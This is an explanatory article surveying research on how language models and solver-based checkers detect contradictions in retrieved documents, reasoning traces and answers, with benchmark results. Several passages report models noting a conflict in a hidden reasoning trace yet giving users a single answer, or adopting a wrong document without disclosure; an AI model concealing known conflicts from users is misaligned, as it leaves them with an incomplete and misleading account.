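# How AI systems detect contradictions in their evidence, reasoning and answers

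## Kinds of contradiction an AI system can meet

Contradiction detection means finding statements that cannot all be true together. It matters for language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to a question, because the material they draw on is often inconsistent. For example, a system asked how much vitamin D to take each day might search the web and find an older guideline of 400 international units (IU) and a newer one of 600 to 800 IU. This example comes from *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for handling such cases. Whether the two figures contradict each other depends on what each refers to.

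Two conflicting figures may come from different years. The dates in the example, 2010 and 2020, are illustrative, but North American advice on vitamin D did change. *Dietary intake of vitamin D in a northern Canadian Dené First Nation* reports that the Institute of Medicine's daily figure for people aged 51 to 70 rose from 400 IU in 1997 to 600 IU in 2011. Each figure is correct for its own year, though clinicians were still using both sets of values at the time of the study.

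Figures that seem to conflict may also apply to different people. The American fact sheet *Vitamin D*, from the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements, lists 400 IU for infants under one, 600 IU for people aged 1 to 70 and 800 IU for those over 70.

Or the two guidelines may define "enough" differently. The fact sheet puts the average requirement, which meets the needs of half of healthy people, at 400 IU. The recommended allowance, which covers 97 to 98% of them, is 600 IU for most adults. Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition (SACN) currently recommends 400 IU for everyone aged four and over. SACN's *Fortifying foods and drinks with vitamin D* (2024) describes this as the intake that keeps most people's blood level at or above 25 nanomoles per litre. The American experts regard 50 as sufficient for most people. Even after the definitions are clear, the two committees still disagree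 about how much vitamin D the body needs.

A strict contradiction would be narrower, such as one page that lists the current American allowance for a 60-year-old as 400 IU and another that lists it as 600. Here, "contradiction" means statements that cannot all be true of the same thing, at the same time and under the same conditions. "Conflict" also includes disagreements that a difference of date, scope or definition might explain.

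### Memory, context and reasoning

A language model draws on two sources of information when it answers a question. One is its memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Research papers call this parametric knowledge. The other is the context, the text that comes with the question, including any facts the user has typed in. Without documents, a model answers the vitamin D question from memory, and it may give an outdated figure if most of its training text was written before the figure was revised.

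In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system runs a search, selects passages and places them alongside the question before the model starts to write. This brings in newer information but also creates more chances for disagreement, some of it only apparent. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, including the start of different company divisions and the first car releases. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) describes a similar problem in databases that store facts without their dates, which makes an ordinary change over time look like a contradiction.

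Many models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Chat products often hide the trace by default, as Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) note in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, so a model can write there that two guidelines conflict without the user seeing it.

### Where a conflict can arise

Seven places matter for the evidence on detection. The examples are invented.

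- **Among the user's own facts:** a user writes that she takes no supplements, and later mentions her daily vitamin D tablet.
- **Between documents:** one page gives the current allowance for a 60-year-old as 400 IU, another as 600 IU.
- **Between context and model memory:** a retrieved page gives 400 IU, but the model answers 600 IU when it has no page to read.
- **Between steps of reasoning:** an early step takes the user's age as 60, and a later step applies the allowance for people over 70.
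- **Between reasoning and final answer:** the working arrives at 600 IU, and the answer recommends 800 IU.
- **Within one answer:** the first paragraph gives 600 IU as the allowance at 60, and the last gives 800 IU.
- **Between repeated answers:** the same question gets 600 IU the first time and 800 IU the second.

Researchers have named some of these contradictions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the usual three kinds: inter-context conflict, where parts of the supplied text disagree; context-memory conflict, where the supplied text disagrees with what the model learned in training; and intra-memory conflict, where the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces intra-memory conflict mainly to disagreements in the training data. None of these terms covers contradictions within a single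 piece of reasoning or a single answer, which a checker can find only by reading what the model wrote.

To show that a document contradicts a model's memory, an experimenter must first establish what the model has in memory. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document present. Without a check like this, a model that follows a false document may have had no conflicting answer in memory.

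### Why sources disagree

How a good answer should handle a conflict depends more on the conflict's cause than on where it occurs. Cattan and colleagues had expert annotators sort 458 search queries, each with about nine results, by the reason for any disagreement among the results. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases. In 115, the answers differed but were compatible. For example, whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city. Another 115 involved opposed opinions or research findings, for example on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Outdated pages caused the conflict in 62 cases, and misinformation in only five. In one of those five, a page gave the date of a television season's last episode as its release date.

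An AI system should respond differently to each cause. It should combine compatible answers, lay out the positions in a genuine debate, prefer the newest figure when one has been updated, and ignore a false page. The gap in the vitamin D pair could have any of the first three causes, since it could come from different age groups, the committees' dispute about blood levels, or a revision.

Telling the causes apart is still hard for current models. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems on 406 of the same queries. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the annotators' label 70% of the time, compared with 35% for answering "no conflict" every time. Eleven "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text, scored between 50% and 67%. Publication dates had no measurable effect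 on the decision models' choices, even though "outdated" is one of the five labels.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts differently, into six types: misinformation, faulty inference, time, level of detail, perspective, and ambiguity, where two things share a name. Two correct diagnoses might conflict in level of detail, for example, if one names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific infection behind it. Cattan and colleagues don't count differences in level of detail as conflicts. A detector that flags such a pair is marked right on one dataset and wrong on the other, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

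Yang and colleagues also separate explicit conflicts, which a reader can find with at most one step of inference, from implicit ones, which take two or more. For example, two different numbers for one allowance are easier to spot than a birth year that puts a user in a different age band from the one a plan assumes. In their collection of 5,781 cases, 93.5% of the temporal conflicts are implicit and none of the ambiguities are.

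### What counts as a hard contradiction

For clashes inside a single answer, the most usable test comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study of models that answer questions about images. Their instructions require a judge to point to two specific passages, A and B. The pair is a hard contradiction only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A and B concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
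- They assume the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The answer has neither withdrawn one of them nor offered it as a mere alternative, so both still stand as claims.

A response can contradict itself in four ways. It can reach two conflicting final conclusions, give one object incompatible attributes, give two values for one quantity, or derive a result that its final answer drops without comment. For example, a response gives two values for one quantity if it counts six circles in a picture and then lists three on the left and four on the right.

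The cases that don't count as contradictions matter as much as the conditions for one. A model that tries 400 IU, rejects it and settles on 600 has corrected itself. "Possibly 400, though 600 cannot be ruled out" is a hedge. "400 IU" and "10 micrograms" are the same dose in different units. An entirely wrong answer can still be consistent, so a contradiction check will pass it.

The same conditions apply to documents, except that the issuing body withdraws the claim. The Institute of Medicine's 1997 figure fails the last condition because the 2011 figure replaced it. Britain's 400 IU figure is still current, but it fails the second condition because it is meant to achieve a different blood level.

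### Entailment classifiers

Researchers who need to check thousands of pairs of statements often use an entailment classifier, a model that reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives the pair one of three labels. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) defines the labels for its human raters. Assuming the premise is true, the pair is an entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

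For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 such pairs. They illustrated the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails that there are animals outdoors. It is neutral on whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, and it contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch.

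The labels depend on what the sentences refer to. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat and the same sinking. The researchers reduced the problem by having each pair describe a single photographed scene, but sentences from retrieved documents may refer to different things. A classifier given only the sentences "adults need 400 IU" and "adults need 600 IU" cannot determine that one figure is British and the other American.

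Annotators and researchers also use the label "contradiction" more loosely than a logician would. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) use a standard definition in which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". In their example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she buys it for her colleagues. The researchers used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences. Among the 275 pairs that people most often called contradictions, an average of 62% chose that label, and no pair got it from all 100.

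Current models can do well on clearer cases. Chan and colleagues tested 13 models on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, matched the majority label 94% of the time, and the smallest matched it 59% of the time.

High scores can also come from cues in the wording. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis correctly labelled 65.5% of items written in the style of a standard dataset, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. Its accuracy fell to 41.9% on items without such cues. Of the contradictions in the standard style, 39% contained a negation word, so a classifier can label some of them correctly by reacting to words like "not", without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

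### Scoring a detector

Four measures recur in studies of detectors. Take a check that runs on 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain a real conflict (the counts are invented):

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real conflicts that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-flag rate is the share of conflict-free cases that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. F1 combines precision and detection rate as twice their product divided by their sum, here 59%, and is low whenever either is low. Accuracy is a poor guide here because this check is right in 89% of cases, while a check that never flagged anything would be right in 90%.

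Precision and F1 also depend on how common conflicts are. If half of the 1,000 cases held a real conflict, the same check, with the same detection and false-flag rates, would have a precision of 89% and an F1 of 84%. Test collections usually contain far more conflicts than ordinary use would. Cattan and colleagues classed 65% of their queries as conflicting, and they warn that this share reflects their choice of queries. A detector's precision is therefore likely to be higher on a benchmark than in ordinary use. Contradiction is hard to judge even on a test set with many failures. The best automatic judge in *Beyond Correctness* reached an F1 of 62.5% against human labels.

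### Noticing, disclosing and resolving

The three steps in handling a contradiction are noticing, disclosing and resolving it, and a detector's flag concerns only the first. Noticing means that the reasoning trace, the model's internal activity or a separate checker's output shows some sign that the system has registered the conflict. Disclosing means telling the user about it in the answer. Resolving means deciding whether to give one figure, give both with their conditions, or abstain because the evidence does not settle the matter.

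A model can do one of the steps well and fail at another. Its reasoning trace may note that the vitamin D guidelines differ, while its answer gives a single figure without comment. The answer may also mention a conflict and still resolve it badly. In one version of this, which Luo and colleagues call "flagged adoption", the output notes that a document clashes with what the model learned in training, but the model follows the document anyway, although the document is wrong. In "silent adoption", the model follows the document and its output shows no sign that it detected a conflict. A model may also give a 60-year-old American the correct 600 IU only because the newer page happened to come first in the search results, and a test that scores only the final figure would give that answer full marks.

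## What logic says a consistency check can show

A contradiction proves that at least one of the statements involved is false, but it does not show which. If one page of a patient's notes gives her age on a certain date as 60 and another gives it as 72, at least one figure must be wrong. Both are wrong if she was 66. Someone has to check a source outside the notes, such as her birth certificate, to find out her actual age.

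Consistency proves even less, because statements are consistent if they could all be true together, even if none of them is. A record that describes a patient as 72 years old, 90 kilograms and on no medicines is consistent even if she is 60, weighs 55 kilograms and takes warfarin. Finding no contradiction in the record therefore does not confirm any of it, and a model can likewise give the same wrong answer every time.

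### Statements that conflict only together

Take three statements about a patient who may be on warfarin or apixaban, two drugs that prevent blood clots:

1. The patient takes warfarin or apixaban.
2. The patient does not take warfarin.
3. The patient does not take apixaban.

Statements 1 and 2 are both true if she takes only apixaban. Statements 1 and 3 are both true if she takes only warfarin, and 2 and 3 are both true if she takes neither. But the three cannot all be true together. A checker that compares two statements at a time, as entailment classifiers usually do, will miss the contradiction.

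The work of comparing pairs also grows quickly. A set of *n* statements has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for 3 statements, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. Checking groups of every size takes far more work. Each statement is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups, or 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 without the empty group and the single statements. This number roughly doubles with each extra statement, reaching 1,048,555 for 20 statements and about 10³⁰ for 100.

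A checker can avoid most of this work by testing the whole set at once, because every group within a consistent set is also consistent. With known methods, even that single test can take exponentially long in the worst case, though modern software is fast on many practical problems.

If the whole set is inconsistent, the checker can look for the source by removing one statement at a time. If the remaining statements still conflict, it leaves that statement out; otherwise it puts it back. This takes only one more test per statement and leaves a conflicting group that would become consistent if any one statement were removed. For the patient above, the group is all three statements, and logic gives no reason to reject one rather than another.

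### Why anything follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Contradictory premises are never all true, so no such situation exists for any conclusion, and every conclusion follows. Logicians call this explosion. Suppose a record states both that a patient takes warfarin and that she does not:

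1. She takes warfarin, so "she takes warfarin or she is allergic to penicillin" is true.
2. She does not take warfarin, so the other half of that sentence must be true, and she is allergic to penicillin.

The same two steps would prove that she is not allergic. A program that only tested whether an answer follows from this record would approve any answer.

The problem also arises when language models translate mathematics into formal statements, because anyone can prove a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for such assumptions. The check caught a faulty statement that the other methods missed, but 21 of its 39 flags across three datasets were false alarms.

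**Paraconsistent logics** prevent explosion by rejecting one of the steps. In a common version, a statement can be both true and false. If "she takes warfarin" is both, then "she takes warfarin or she is allergic to penicillin" is true whatever her allergies are, and step 2 fails. The conflict about warfarin no longer affects unrelated questions. But a doctor also uses step 2 to get from "warfarin or apixaban" and "not warfarin" to "apixaban". A logic that rejects the step loses this inference unless a special rule restores it where nothing conflicts.

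*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) applies a paraconsistent logic to language models. It uses one prompt to test whether the model can verify an answer and a separate prompt to test whether it can refute it. Unlike a single true-or-false question, the two prompts distinguish a model that does both, whose memory may contain a conflict, from one that does neither, which may lack the relevant knowledge.

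**Belief revision** restores consistency by giving up statements, preferably as few as possible. Dropping any one of the three statements about warfarin and apixaban would be enough, so the method needs a ranking to determine which one to drop. If statement 1 comes from a two-year-old letter and the other two come from this morning's appointment, it is sensible to rank statement 1 lowest and drop it. The ranking must be based on information outside the logic, such as dates or the reliability of sources, and a bad ranking can result in dropping a true statement.

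**Halting** means drawing no conclusions until someone has settled the conflict. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained models to check the premises first and stop if they conflicted. Their puzzles consist of facts, if-then rules and yes-or-no questions. To create a conflict, they added a fact that contradicted the others. They counted "False" as the correct answer to every question in such a puzzle.

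Three small models without this training solved every ordinary puzzle but none of the contradictory ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 56.0% of the questions in contradictory puzzles correctly, and Google's Gemma-3-4B answered 43.9%. GPT-4o often pointed out the contradiction but continued reasoning anyway, for example concluding B from "A implies B", "A" and "not B". After the training, models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters solved every puzzle of both kinds.

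The untrained models' score of zero exaggerates how badly they did, because one wrong answer fails a whole puzzle, whereas GPT-4o's score counts each question separately. All the puzzles also come from one template. Bao and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary English sentence pairs, where a small model trained with it recognised 89.4% of contradictions, compared with 34.1% after standard training. That test contained only contradictions, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flags pairs that don't contradict each other.

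Answering "False" when the premises conflict would also be a poor policy for users. Someone who asks whether a patient takes warfarin and gets "False" cannot tell whether the patient doesn't take it or the records disagree. A practical checker needs a separate result for conflicting premises.

### Checkers that use a solver

Some checkers translate text into formal logic and pass it to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver can also test whether a conclusion follows from premises by adding the conclusion's negation to them. If the resulting set is inconsistent, the conclusion follows.

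Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use this method to check reasoning traces. For each step in a trace, their system does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver tests the formula against everything accepted so far. If they conflict, the system logs a contradiction and leaves the step out.
3. If there is no conflict, the solver tests whether the step follows from what the system has accepted. If it does, the system accepts the step too.
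4. If it does not follow, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system drops any that conflict with the accepted statements. If the step still does not follow, the system logs it as "ungrounded".

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the reasoning is that he is 18 or younger. This does not follow from his birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then passes.

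Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would contradict this premise. By their own definitions, it would only be ungrounded, because a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. A contradiction would require another premise, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 by the end of 2023. A step can therefore be wrong without contradicting anything the checker has accepted.

VeriCoT works like belief revision in which the earliest statement always takes priority. If the system accepts a false premise early on, it will reject a correct later step that conflicts with it. If two passages in a source document disagree, it may drop one of them without logging an error.

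Most reasoning traces did not pass the check, but those that did were more likely to have a correct final answer:

| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a similar tool called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy, such as one on parental leave, and language models turn it into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver checks them against the rules.

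AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time staff with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they can take it, the answer "yes" is VALID. An answer that contradicts the rules is INVALID, and one that depends on missing information is SATISFIABLE.

The result is IMPOSSIBLE when the user's statements conflict with each other ("I'm full-time and also part-time") or with the rules, or when the rules themselves conflict. The result can list the rules involved, which helps a developer see whether the policy is at fault. In the paper behind the product, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues test for IMPOSSIBLE before INVALID or VALID. Without that order, contradictory premises would support any answer, by the principle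 of explosion.

The tool only reports its findings, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The company's own software decides whether to tell the user about a conflict. Rewriting the chatbot's answer is unlikely to resolve the conflict. When An and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers, 83.3% of the INVALID ones became VALID within five rounds, but none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones did, because the conflict in those cases was in the question or the rules, which a new answer cannot change.

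AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues got more mixed results when they ran the tool three times on 563 answers about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. It wrongly approved an answer in only 10 of 1,689 decisions, which they report as 99.4% "soundness", though a tool that never approved anything would score 100% on that measure. It approved just 14.9% of the valid answers, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%.

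An and colleagues argue that this caution suits regulated industries, where a false approval is worse than sending a question to a human. But only four of the 563 answers had contradictory conditions, too few to measure how well the tool detects them.

### Rules with exceptions

Many claims are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless an exception applies. "Adults take the standard dose" is defeasible if adults with kidney disease should take less. Learning that a patient has kidney disease cancels the conclusion that she should take the standard dose. In classical logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion, so a checker that treats a defeasible rule as strict will report contradictions where there are none.

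An and colleagues found this problem in an airline's refund policy. The policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The software turned the denial and this exception into strict rules that contradict each other when a passenger is refused boarding. The checker returned IMPOSSIBLE, although a human reader would see that the exception overrides the general rule.

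One solution is to write the exception into the first rule. Another is to use a formal language that lets exceptions override general rules, such as Catala, a programming language for legislation. An and colleagues revised the airline's rules by hand, which took several person-hours. On 62 test answers, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%.

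### Errors in translation

A solver's guarantee applies to the formulas it receives, which may not mean the same as the original text. A bad translation can create a false contradiction, as in the refund policy, or hide a real one. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated terms if the translation gives them different names. Similarly, if a model uses separate terms for warfarin and its brand name Coumadin, the solver will find no conflict between "takes Coumadin" and "does not take warfarin". *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists other errors to check for, including reversed if-then rules, misplaced negations and possibilities stated as facts.

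In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often three small language models correctly translated sentences into logical formulas. On three standard datasets, between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations matched the reference formula. On a set of long sentences designed to be difficult, only 23.1% of the translations matched, and 43% were not well-formed formulas.

Clark and Katz also built a filter for bad translations. It uses a hand-written English grammar to work out what a sentence could mean, and it accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of those meanings. For example, "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, so the filter accepts a formula for either reading. When a reasoning program used only accepted translations, all its answers were correct. But it could answer only 25.5% to 70.2% of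 the questions, depending on the dataset, because it couldn't answer a question if the filter had rejected any of its premises.

Larger models also have trouble with legal text. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas. Because there were no reference formulas, each model translated a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas. Before any repairs, they matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.

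These figures are not direct error rates, because the first formula may be right even if the two don't match. The mistake may have come later. Two matching formulas may also both be wrong, for example if both leave out the same condition. An entailment classifier labelled about 16% of the rules with matching formulas as changed in meaning, although Amrollahi and colleagues warn that it is unreliable on legal text. Translation back into English also turned some exceptions into positive rules, and the second formula then reversed their meaning.

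AWS tries to catch translation errors by having several models translate the same text. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut the share of valid answers approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. Agreement does not help if the formal rules have no term for something important. In AWS's example, a student with a fake doctor's note claims the right to hand in homework late. If the rules cannot represent a fake note, the checker may approve the claim.

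## Experiments that plant contradictions in the input

A solver can check formal statements, but most people give their documents to a language model as they are. To find out whether the model would mention a contradiction in them, researchers plant one. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Take a text with no conflict on the point in question.
2. Insert a statement that conflicts with something in the text, or insert two statements that conflict with each other.
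3. Ask a question whose answer depends on those statements, without mentioning any conflict.
4. Check whether the model's answer gives both versions or only one.

Because researchers plant the contradiction themselves, they know what a good answer should mention. They can also test the model on the original text as a control and vary one thing at a time, such as where the inserted statement appears. If the contradiction is about an invented country, the model has no prior knowledge favouring either side.

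*Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a model receives incompatible evidence and gives a single answer without revealing the conflict. This differs from hallucination, where nothing in the text supports the answer. Kurfalı also distinguishes ordinary questions from tests that tell the model to look for inconsistencies, a warning that can change the results a great deal.

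Researchers have planted contradictions in inputs since at least 2021, when some replaced names in a passage with others of the same type. *ContraDoc*, a 2024 dataset by Li, Raheja and Kumar, tests whether models can find contradictions within one document when told to look for them. According to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), each contradiction in the dataset can be traced to a single sentence. Researchers have since planted conflicts in tax facts and have also paired health documents that disagree.

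The main drawback of planting contradictions is that they are less realistic. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) argue in *WikiContradict* that artificial conflicts are mostly explicit and lack the complexity of real ones. But real conflicts take much more work to collect. Hou and colleagues checked 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark inconsistencies, and only 130 were valid. Annotating a tag took about half an hour on average.

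### Contradictory premises in a chain of reasoning

A logic puzzle is the simplest input in which to plant a contradiction. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seven were instruction-tuned models, which reply directly, and nine were reasoning models, which write out their working first.

In a simplified version of their puzzle, A is true, and the rules are "if A then B", "if B then C" and so on up to F. The model must say whether F is true by answering "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The planted contradiction is the statement "C is false". To find the conflict, the model has to work out that the rules make C true. It cannot find the conflict by matching words, because the question is about F. The real puzzles used random strings instead of letters and included at least one irrelevant rule.

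Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer to a contradictory puzzle. They also gave the models chains without contradictions, where the correct answer was "True", so a model that always answered "Indeterminate" would fail those. All seven instruction-tuned models solved every clean chain of 128 steps, and the reasoning models solved between 70% and 100% of them. With a contradiction in a chain of only five steps, the results were far worse:

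| Model | Correct on contradictory puzzles | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| gpt-oss 20B | 72.5% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 72.5% | 40 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller machine | 71.4% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.5% | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 52.5% | 40 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger machine | 47.5% | 40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.5% | 40 |
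| Gemma 4 12B, QAT version | 7.5% | 40 |
| **Instruction-tuned models** | | |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.3% | 320 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 320 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini, Granite 3.3 8B | 0% each | 40 each |

Islam and colleagues set a reliability threshold of 95%, and no reasoning model reached it. The instruction-tuned models got one answer right in 840 trials, usually answering "True" as if the contradiction were not there. The two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, did no better than the smaller ones.

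The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama was right in 90% of puzzles when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first. Three other small reasoning models also did better when it came last. Phi-4 on the larger machine and DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when it came first, and gpt-oss scored about the same either way.

These comparisons are rough because each model had only 20 puzzles per position. A difference between 90% and 55% is 18 correct answers against 11. For gpt-oss, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from 57% to 84%. Phi-4's score of 71.4% on the smaller machine is even less certain, because 33 of its 40 trials ran out of space and did not count.

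The scoring also makes it hard to say how many contradictions the models detected. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. The prompt required a one-word answer, and the scoring program removed the reasoning trace before reading that answer, so a model that noted the contradiction in its trace and then answered "True" got no credit. Bao and colleagues counted "False" as the correct response to contradictory premises in the logic puzzles described earlier, but that answer would be marked wrong here.

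A model could also get credit without noticing a contradiction. It might take "C is false" to mean that the chain breaks at C, and conclude that the premises don't determine whether F is true. That reasoning also leads to "Indeterminate", but it overlooks that the other premises prove C.

Islam and colleagues tested only models that ran on consumer graphics cards, and none of the leading commercial ones. When the paper came out in November 2026, stronger models were already available, including GPT-6, which the researchers used to help prepare the manuscript.

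### Conflicting facts in long texts

Most users ask about documents rather than logic puzzles. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a standard test of how well a model reads long documents, researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) instead hid three statements that could not all be true. For example, a text of about 5,000 words from Wikipedia would name three different cities as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented place: Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth. The model then had to answer "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?"

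They ran the full test on eight open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. On average, 82.6% of answers gave only one of the three names. Another 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share of answers that gave only one name ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma-2-9B.

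Stating a name five times instead of once raised the odds of a model choosing it 63-fold for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3-fold for Llama-3.3-70B. In a document collection, a model could therefore choose an error copied across several pages over a correct figure that appears once. Some models also favoured particular invented names, which shows that made-up words are not always neutral.

Larger commercial models did much better. In a pilot with 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the conflict and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling did not run them on the full set, partly because of the cost.

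A follow-up study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested twelve models, including the newer GPT-5.2. They inserted two sentences into each collection of news articles. The sentences named different people in the same role, such as the original lead singer of an invented band. Most collections mixed two of five languages: Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish.

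Each of the twelve models answered 2,400 questions about mixed-language collections at each length. When the collections were about 1,000 words long, the models gave both names in 85 of 28,800 answers (0.3%), and GPT-5.2 never did. At about 25,000 words, they gave both names even less often, and 15% of answers contained neither name.

The language of a sentence determined which name a model chose in fewer than 10% of cases. In those cases, the models usually chose a name in another language over the one in Russian. Poor reading of Russian does not explain this, because the models could generally find names in Russian when there was no competing name.

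There is an obvious objection to these figures. The prompt ended with the instruction "Answer with only the full name", so a model that mentioned the conflict would have disobeyed the user. Östling and Kurfalı included the instruction to imitate a user who wants nothing but a name. They then repeated part of the experiment without it, using both mixed-language and single-language collections:

| Model | Length of text | Both names, with the instruction | Both names, without it |
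|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 (0.1%) | 1,113 of 3,000 (37.1%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 (0.03%) | 367 of 3,000 (12.2%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 (0.4%) |

The instruction therefore accounts for a large part of GPT-5.2's failure to mention the contradiction, but not all of it. Without the instruction, and with a text of only about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 still gave a single name 63% of the time. Comparing these results with the GPT-4o pilot does not reliably show that newer models have become worse, because the pilot had no such instruction and its texts contained three competing answers instead of two.

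Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to current systems. Östling and Kurfalı set the reasoning models to their lowest level of effort, and they warn that the results may not hold at higher settings. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Some of the planted pairs are also not strict contradictions. One pair names two people as the editor of the same newspaper, in articles published about three weeks apart. A newspaper can have two editors, or replace one in that time. A careful answer would still mention both names, but a model that gives only one has not necessarily missed a contradiction.

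Models find more contradictions when they are told to look for them. In a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, cited by Östling and Kurfalı, the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to search for them. When the models searched for naturally occurring contradictions, only about half of the ones they flagged were real. Östling and Kurfalı describe the results on *ContraDoc* as similar.

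### The effect of a warning

*WikiContradict* used real conflicts instead of planted ones to compare answers given with and without a warning. Hou and colleagues collected 253 questions, each with two Wikipedia passages that support different answers. In one case, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a French liqueur. About a third of the conflicts are implicit. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* sinking, while the other gives only how many people were aboard and how many died, so the reader has to subtract.

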